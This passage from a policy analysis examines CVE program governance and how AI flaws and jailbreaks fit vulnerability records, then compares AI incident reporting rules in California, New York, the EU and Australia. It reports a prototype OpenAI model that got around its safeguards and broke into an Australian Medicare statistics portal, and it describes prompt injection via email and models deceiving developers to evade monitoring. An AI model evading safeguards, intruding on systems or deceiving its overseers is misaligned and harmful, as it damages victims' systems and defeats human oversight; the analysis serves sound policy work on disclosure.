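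These are good reasons for vendors to handle most reports, but much weaker reasons to let a vendor hear the first appeal against its own decision, because appeals should be far less common than reports.

### The contract that nearly lapsed

In April 2025 the program almost lost its funding. MITRE revealed that its contract with the US government was about to expire with no renewal in place, and CISA extended it the evening before it ran out. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the contract was worth $57.8 million and that the extension could run until 16 March 2026.

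Existing numbers would still have worked after a lapse, but the services for publishing new ones might have stopped. Security companies would then have had to invent their own names for new flaws, and a customer with two scanning tools might not have known whether both had found the same flaw.

Some members of the program's board had spent the previous year planning a non-profit CVE Foundation to take over, and they announced it just before the extension. In a statement quoted in Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025), they questioned the "sustainability and neutrality" of a global resource that depended on one government. They wanted to remove "a single point of failure", according to Security Boulevard's *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program* (2025).

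Europe was already building an alternative. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, opened its own vulnerability database in May 2025. It gives flaws European identifiers but links them to CVE numbers and takes much of its information from CVE records. Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, CIRCL, started GCVE, a decentralised system in which each participating organisation issues numbers under its own rules. No single funder can stop GCVE by cancelling a contract, but two organisations can more easily give the same flaw different numbers, which is the problem CVE exists to solve.

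Dependence on one public funder is a different weakness from control by industry. The US government could have halted the program without altering any records, whereas a vendor can keep its own flaws out of the records however well funded the program is. Fixing one weakness can make the other worse. A foundation would need donors, and the companies with the most money and the greatest interest in CVE are often the vendors. If they paid $40 million of a $50 million budget, the program would no longer depend on the US government, but it could not easily discipline them. The European database protects against a loss of American funding, but any record it copies from a vendor has the same omissions as the original.

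### Who governs CVE now

The immediate funding problem is over. CISA told the board in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", according to a report on longform.social. But daily.dev's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* describes the new contract as opaque even to board members, so they can't judge how secure the money is.

CISA wants to remain in charge of CVE. In September 2025 it argued against privatising the program on the grounds that private organisations would put shareholders ahead of national security. This is a reasonable objection to a company running CVE, but a non-profit foundation has no shareholders. CISA's concern about conflicts of interest also applies to the vendors that already number their own flaws, and CISA hasn't proposed to stop them.

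Legislators have considered making CISA's role permanent by writing it into the 2027 defence bill, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in June in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*. A law would make it harder for an official to let the program lapse, but Congress would still have to fund it.

The board approves the rules for numbering bodies. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 19 August list 24 members. Eight work for companies that sell software or hardware, including Microsoft, its subsidiary GitHub, Red Hat, Broadcom and CrowdStrike. Four come from US government agencies and one from MITRE, while seven have no employer listed. Vendors therefore have a lot of influence but, on these figures, no majority.

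The latest rules don't look like the work of a captured board. Besides the ban on restrictive terms, they give numbering bodies more guidance on treating insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, which could mean more records for vendors to publish. The board must also give notice of rule changes and let participants comment. Its minutes are public, unlike those of the European committee JTC 21, but they summarise discussions without recording who argued for what.

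In September 2026 CISA published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the plan mentions conflicts of interest as something the program might measure but sets no targets or deadlines. Publishing each vendor's refusals to assign CVE numbers would be a good first step.

AI developers are also getting a larger role. Cybersecurity Dive's *CVE Program eyes automation and globalization to weather AI ‘vulnpocalypse’* reports that the program recently gave OpenAI and Anthropic temporary permission to number flaws that their models find in certain software. Under the six-month trial described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, the companies must have people validate the findings. They may not number a flaw in a product whose supplier is itself a numbering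 body, so vendors that number their own flaws keep that control even when an AI company finds the problem. For other suppliers' products, the companies can assign a number after 72 hours if nobody else has.

### Which AI flaws get a number?

An ordinary bug in AI software fits CVE well. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, once had a feature that ran a model's answer to a maths question as code. An attacker could write a question that made it run harmful code. The flaw received a number, CVE-2023-29374, and a list of affected versions, like a bug in any other program. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collected 116 vulnerabilities in software that uses or supports language models.

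Under CVE rules, a numbering body can't refuse a number solely because the product uses AI or runs in the cloud, but vendors can still set narrow policies. OpenAI (2025) numbers flaws in its own products, but generally not those on its servers, which it can fix without any action by customers. Customers might still want to know if such a flaw had exposed their conversations. CVE has a tag for products that exist only as hosted services, so the format doesn't prevent OpenAI from publishing records of these flaws.

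Many AI companies haven't decided what to do with such reports. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting vulnerabilities. Only 18% explicitly addressed AI security.

Unsafe behaviour by a model is much harder to fit into a CVE record. If a malicious email makes an AI agent forward someone's private messages, the attacker has breached confidentiality, which is part of CVE's definition of a vulnerability. If a user persuades a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon, the answer may be dangerous, but the user has not necessarily broken into anything. OpenAI excludes such "jailbreaks" from its policy, along with false answers and other ways around its content rules. The CVE rules also advise against assigning CVE numbers to methods of evading "inherently imperfect" detection,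 unless the detection is fundamentally ineffective. A vendor could reasonably apply this advice to a filter that blocks most harmful requests.

Jailbreaks can also be hard to reproduce. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 3% of the time, a vendor that tries it 20 times has a 54% chance of never seeing that answer (0.97²⁰), and could reject a valid report in good faith. A record for this flaw would need to include the number of attempts and the failure rate, as a good evaluation record does.

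There may be no clear fix to record either. If further training reduces the failure rate from 3% to 0.5%, the model is safer, but the flaw still exists. The same training might make another prompt more effective. CVE normally separates flaws that developers can fix independently, so it is unclear whether 1,000 wordings of a jailbreak should count as one vulnerability or 1,000. Frequent, unannounced updates to hosted models are less of an obstacle, because a CVE record can identify a product by date as well as by version.

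The CVE program has stretched its definitions before. In 2016 its board discussed flaws in smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, without reaching a conclusion. Two years later people began to request numbers for these flaws, and MITRE assigned about 500. *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database* recounts that the board then accepted such reports without a formal vote, even though some people argued that they didn't meet several of the criteria. The current rules require the program to consider changes if a consensus develops about a new kind of "Vulnerability-like" issue.

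A similar decision on jailbreaks would give researchers a common way to refer to them, but it could add thousands of records that customers can't act on. Until the program makes that decision, most reports of unsafe behaviour will probably go only to the developer. OpenAI asks people to send these reports through "dedicated channels", and its CVE policy doesn't promise a public record of them.

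## AI incident reports: who defines them, receives them and reads them

Some reports of unsafe AI behaviour must now go to a government as well as to the developer. California has required developers to report certain serious events to the state since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The European Union also imposes reporting duties, and the largest developers warn one another through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. But the developer usually decides whether an event is serious enough to report, and the public can read almost none of the reports. When an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company didn't tell the government until September.

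### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to report any "critical safety incident". The term covers four kinds of event.

- Someone gains access to, changes or steals a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this results in death or injury.
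- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model that evades control. Only the last of the four kinds of event can qualify before anyone is harmed.

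The final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, set out in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same definition. The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk systems, which will matter mainly from December 2027, and another for the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice adds deadlines to the second duty for companies that sign it. The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is based on an agreement its members signed in March 2025.

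| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The same harms and, under the Code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Flaws, threats and worrying capabilities |
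| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | None published |
| Who judges first? | Developer | Developer | Provider | Developer | Member |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | National authority | EU AI Office | Other members |
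| Public access | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | None guaranteed | None guaranteed | None |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by member states | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None published |

Both states also require a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

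Under both state laws, a frontier developer with annual revenue of $500 million or less has the same duty to report but faces no fine for failing to do so. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, a $1 million fine is about 0.0015% of that revenue, while the EU's maximum fine would be almost $2 billion.

A regulator can dispute a developer's judgment that an event wasn't reportable only if it learns of the event. California lets members of the public report incidents too, but its Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's.

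California's office may accept compliance with a federal law or guidance document instead, if the federal reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent. The developer might then not have to send California anything, but New York would still require a copy. Rules from the private Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would not qualify, so the companies could not write their own substitute for the law.

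The Frontier Model Forum's exchange is useful because a prompt that defeats one company's safeguards often works on another's model. A quick private warning can prevent harm, while a public one might help attackers. But outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members have exchanged or whether anyone acted on them, so the exchange works well only in addition to public reporting.

### What a report contains

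California's law requires the reporting form to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the model was in internal use. The form doesn't have to cover which version of the model was involved, who was affected or whether the developer has warned them, although the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) could add those questions. According to Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, the official portal accepts confidential reports from developers and the public. A developer that later learns more may amend its report but doesn't have to.

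The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, has designed a more detailed common format. Its framework, published in February 2025, has 29 fields on the event, the harm, the people affected, the economic setting and the AI system. Only seven are mandatory, covering basics such as a title and a description, and most of the technical detail is optional. This suits a format that victims and journalists should also be able to use, since they can't know how a company trained its model. Developers usually do, so a regulator that adopted the format could require them to fill in more fields.

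The OECD also separates an incident, in which an AI system has led to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to an incident. Its reporting format therefore covers near misses that California's definition mostly leaves out. But the framework doesn't require anyone to file a report or any authority to read one.

The public has been able to look up AI incidents in the AI Incident Database since 2020. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group reports about the same event under one number. Stanford's AI Index counted 233 incidents from the database for 2024, 56% more than for 2023, though some of the increase may reflect greater press attention. Developers don't control the database, but most of its entries are based on news coverage, so a developer can keep an event out by not disclosing it, much as a software vendor can keep its own flaw out of CVE.

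Even a well-designed reporting form can leave gaps in who learns about an incident. Suppose Heron 4, an invented model, copies a hospital's staff files during training and nobody is hurt. Under California's definition, its developer would probably not have to report this. If someone filed a report in the OECD format but left the optional details about the model blank, a researcher might never learn that an incident at a second hospital had the same cause. If the developer told only the Frontier Model Forum, its competitors would know about the copying but the hospital would not.

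California's annual summary would not fill these gaps either. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. It will cover only incidents the office has reviewed, in anonymised and aggregated form and without trade secrets. If every developer decided that none of its events qualified, the summary could accurately show no reported incidents. The law also exempts individual reports from public records requests. The office may send them to the governor and legislators, but legislators may receive redacted copies, CalMatters (2025) reports.

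### How the trigger moved from risk to harm

New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* summarises the June 2025 bill, in which a "safety incident" included events that gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, such as a frontier model acting on its own in a way no user had requested. An earlier print of the bill from the New York State Senate also listed the theft of a model's weights, the critical failure of controls and the unauthorised use of a model. It defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or $1 billion of damage. Developers had to report evidence of increased risk even if no harm had occurred.

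In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of New York's RAISE Act with text nearly copied from SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). After the sponsors agreed to amend the bill, she signed the original on 19 December and the amendment on 27 March 2026 (dates from Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment replaced the definition of an incident and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

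California had made a similar change a few months earlier. The San Francisco Public Press compared the texts and found that lawmakers there changed SB 53's reporting trigger in the weeks before they passed it. One late amendment required developers to report stolen model weights only if the theft led to death or injury. New York got the same result by copying just 12 lines. The outlet describes both laws as applying only after harm, which is nearly right but overlooks the category for deceptive models.

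Lobbying over the New York bill was heavy, but it doesn't show that a company asked for the new definition. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million and attacked one of the bill's sponsors, Alex Bores. Another group spent over $100,000 on digital ads in the weeks before Hochul's decision. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* reports that the trade groups NetChoice and Chamber of Progress also opposed the bill.

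The closest evidence concerns Tech:NYC, an industry association that held a fundraiser for Hochul. Dayen, in *The American Prospect*, reports that its representative said it wanted the bill to look more like California's law, and Hochul then proposed such a change. But Lapowsky, in *New York’s governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, cites unnamed sources who said the proposal went further than Tech:NYC had asked and that the group preferred some of the original wording. Hochul's spokesperson denied that donations affect her decisions, and supporters of the bill had also raised about $250,000 for her.

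The bill's other sponsor, Senator Andrew Gounardes, told the Public Press that he had felt "a lot of pressure" from venture capitalists and confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach. In California, the sponsor of SB 53 didn't respond to a request for records of his contacts with industry, and legislative officials declined to release them, so no company's published submission explains the change in either state.

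The history of the reporting deadline is clearer. Hochul's draft replaced New York's 72-hour deadline with California's 15-day one, according to Dayen, but the 72-hour deadline survived the negotiations, so industry didn't get the weaker version. This was a useful concession, though a shorter deadline does little for events that developers no longer have to report.

The new definition moved the law away from its stated purpose of warning the government about emerging risks, and developers gained because they have fewer events to report. But Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires proof that the industry's own action caused the change, and that proof is missing. The refusal to release records in California makes such proof hard to find, but it doesn't show that the industry caused the change.

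A harm trigger is also defensible, because companies can more easily agree on whether someone was injured than on whether an event is "demonstrable evidence" of increased risk, and because having one definition in two states saves legal work. But it leaves out most of the warnings. If an agent that escapes its controls injures someone one time in 300, an average of 299 escapes will injure no one before the developer must report one as a loss of control. The legislators could have kept specific near misses, such as stolen weights, in the definition and dropped the vaguer ones.

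New York could still recover some of what it lost. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, its new office may consider additional reporting and publication requirements, and large developers must fund the office through a levy that neither California's law nor earlier versions of the bill included. The levy gives the companies no vote on the office's decisions.

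### The break-in at the Medicare portal

The Medicare Statistics Reporting Service publishes figures about Australia's public health insurance. On 18 June 2026 a prototype OpenAI model that was still in training got around its safeguards, sought access to the service's portal and broke into a section that held private files. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) reports that OpenAI alerted the government in September by messaging a generic inbox that staff check once a day. An AP report on Boston 25 News adds that the information the model took has since become public, and that it isn't clear whether the break-in violated Australian law.

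OpenAI apologised for the breach and its slow response. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, called the effect on government systems minor but the delay "completely unacceptable". At least 75 days had passed before OpenAI sent the message, and the inbox, though a poor choice, probably added about a day at most.

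The deadlines below assume that OpenAI noticed the break-in on the day it happened. If it noticed later, each deadline would be later by the same amount.

| Rule | Did OpenAI have to report? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only if the agent's behaviour met the test for deception | 3 July |
| RAISE Act, final version | No, because it was not yet in force | 21 June, had it applied |
| RAISE Act, as first passed | Probably, had it not been amended | 21 June |
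| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | 23 June |
| Frontier Model Forum | No | None |
| Australian law | No specific duty to report AI incidents | None |

Under SB 53, the break-in doesn't fit the first three kinds of incident because there are no reports of deaths or injuries and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth kind is possible because the agent got around restrictions, but OpenAI would have had to conclude that the agent had deceived the company itself and that this showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could have decided in good faith that either condition wasn't met.

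A California report might not have helped Australia anyway. The law lets the state pass reports to the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the US federal government, but it doesn't mention foreign governments. Large developers must also send California summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A summary could have mentioned the break-in, but the summaries are also confidential.

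New York's original definition fits much better, because the agent was doing something no user had requested. The original law would have taken effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it and three months before the break-in, so the amendment made a practical difference. The older text would still not have settled the matter, because OpenAI could have argued that a minor intrusion wasn't evidence of an increased risk to 100 lives. Any report would have gone to New York's attorney general and emergency services division, not to Australia.

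OpenAI has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches that involve a model. It is debatable whether this breach was serious enough and whether the EU's rules cover an unreleased model's actions in Australia. Australia's data breach law puts the main duty to notify on the organisation that holds the data. In this case that was the victim, which could report the breach only if it knew about it.

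So no rule clearly required OpenAI to notify the government whose website its agent had entered. A fairly simple rule would have required this. If an AI agent entered another organisation's computer system without permission, whoever ran the agent would have to tell the system's owner within 72 hours of finding out. Nobody would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, and the owner could start looking for damage as soon as it was told.

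### Australia's plan

The Australian government ordered a Rapid Review of the incident and released its 18 recommendations on 10 November. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the review, led by the prime minister's department, recommended considering mandatory reporting, with deadlines, of misaligned behaviour and of cyber incidents caused by agents. It also recommended exploring protections for people and companies that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, and considering criminal law changes for serious misconduct. The government accepted all 18 recommendations.

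On the same day, the Australian government announced a law for frontier AI companies that operate in Australia. The companies would have to notify the government of incidents "rapidly", secure their models during development and after release, allow independent evaluations and publish their safety frameworks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise.

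The plan would cover the Medicare incident if the final law requires companies to report misaligned behaviour (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions) even when it harms no one. But models do unintended things all the time, and most of them are trivial. If a company ran a million agent tasks a day and 0.1% of them involved some misaligned behaviour, it would have to send the regulator 1,000 reports a day. The law will need to set a threshold for reporting, such as when a model enters someone else's system, disables a security control or hides an action from the developer.

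Developers will have good arguments for setting that threshold high, and they know better than anyone how often each kind of event occurs. The Australian government hasn't yet defined "incident", "frontier company" or "rapidly", so the consultation is the obvious place for developers to influence the text. The government could publish every submission along with each draft of the definition, so that people could see who had asked for a change, which they can't do for California's late amendments.

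### Secrecy, immunity and the aviation example

Companies report less if a regulator can use the report to punish them. Australia's parliamentary committee on AI therefore recommended expanding "limited use" protections. When a company volunteers information, these protections restrict how the government may use it in later enforcement. The November announcement didn't mention them, but the government has accepted the review's recommendation to explore similar protections.

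These protections would have a downside for the public. Suppose a company hides a break-in for three months, then reports it just before a journalist publishes the story. If the report shielded the company from a fine, the company would have gained from the delay. A promise of secrecy could also leave other potential victims unaware that they should check their systems.

American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain after a similar misunderstanding about their approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to get the warning to other airlines.

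The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a confidential reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 the space agency NASA, which cannot punish pilots and does not make aircraft, took over the reports. The FAA pays for the program, but NASA receives the reports, removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database.

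The FAA generally waives the fine or suspension for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days, if it was unintentional and involved no crime or accident. The pilot also needs a clean record for the previous five years. The deadline avoids much of the problem with late reports. Under a similar rule for AI, OpenAI would have lost its protection long before September unless it had only just discovered the break-in.

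The program received about 400 reports a month at first and now receives around 100,000 a year. Some of this growth comes from heavier air traffic and easier online forms, and no comparison group isolates the effect of NASA's independence. Voluntary reports also can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows how many people did not report it. Still, the program is unlikely to have grown this much if people distrusted it.

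Confidential reporting is also only one part of the American aviation system. An airline must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of an accident, and the board publishes its findings with the airline's name. The confidential program collects near misses and mistakes that investigators would otherwise never hear about. California has adopted the less useful part of each approach. It keeps reports of serious harm confidential and doesn't require reports of most near misses.

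Parts of the aviation program would be hard to copy for AI. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, so removing a name from a report usually hides who made the mistake. With only a handful of frontier developers, a detailed report of a break-in would often identify the company even without its name. The protection in aviation also mainly helps individuals, who may lose their livelihood over an honest error, whereas a large AI company can easily afford a modest fine.

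For AI, the strongest protection should therefore go to employees and outside evaluators. SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger to California's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. The law doesn't protect them for reports to a foreign government. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that it also doesn't protect evaluators from retaliation. An evaluator that reports an incident could lose access to the developer's next model.

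An independent body without power over the companies could accept confidential reports from both groups and publish what the reports had in common. A separate rule could require the companies to report break-ins and other serious events to the regulator within a few days. The regulator could keep each of these reports secret while the company fixed the problem, then publish it under the company's name after 90 days unless the regulator had a specific security reason to wait.
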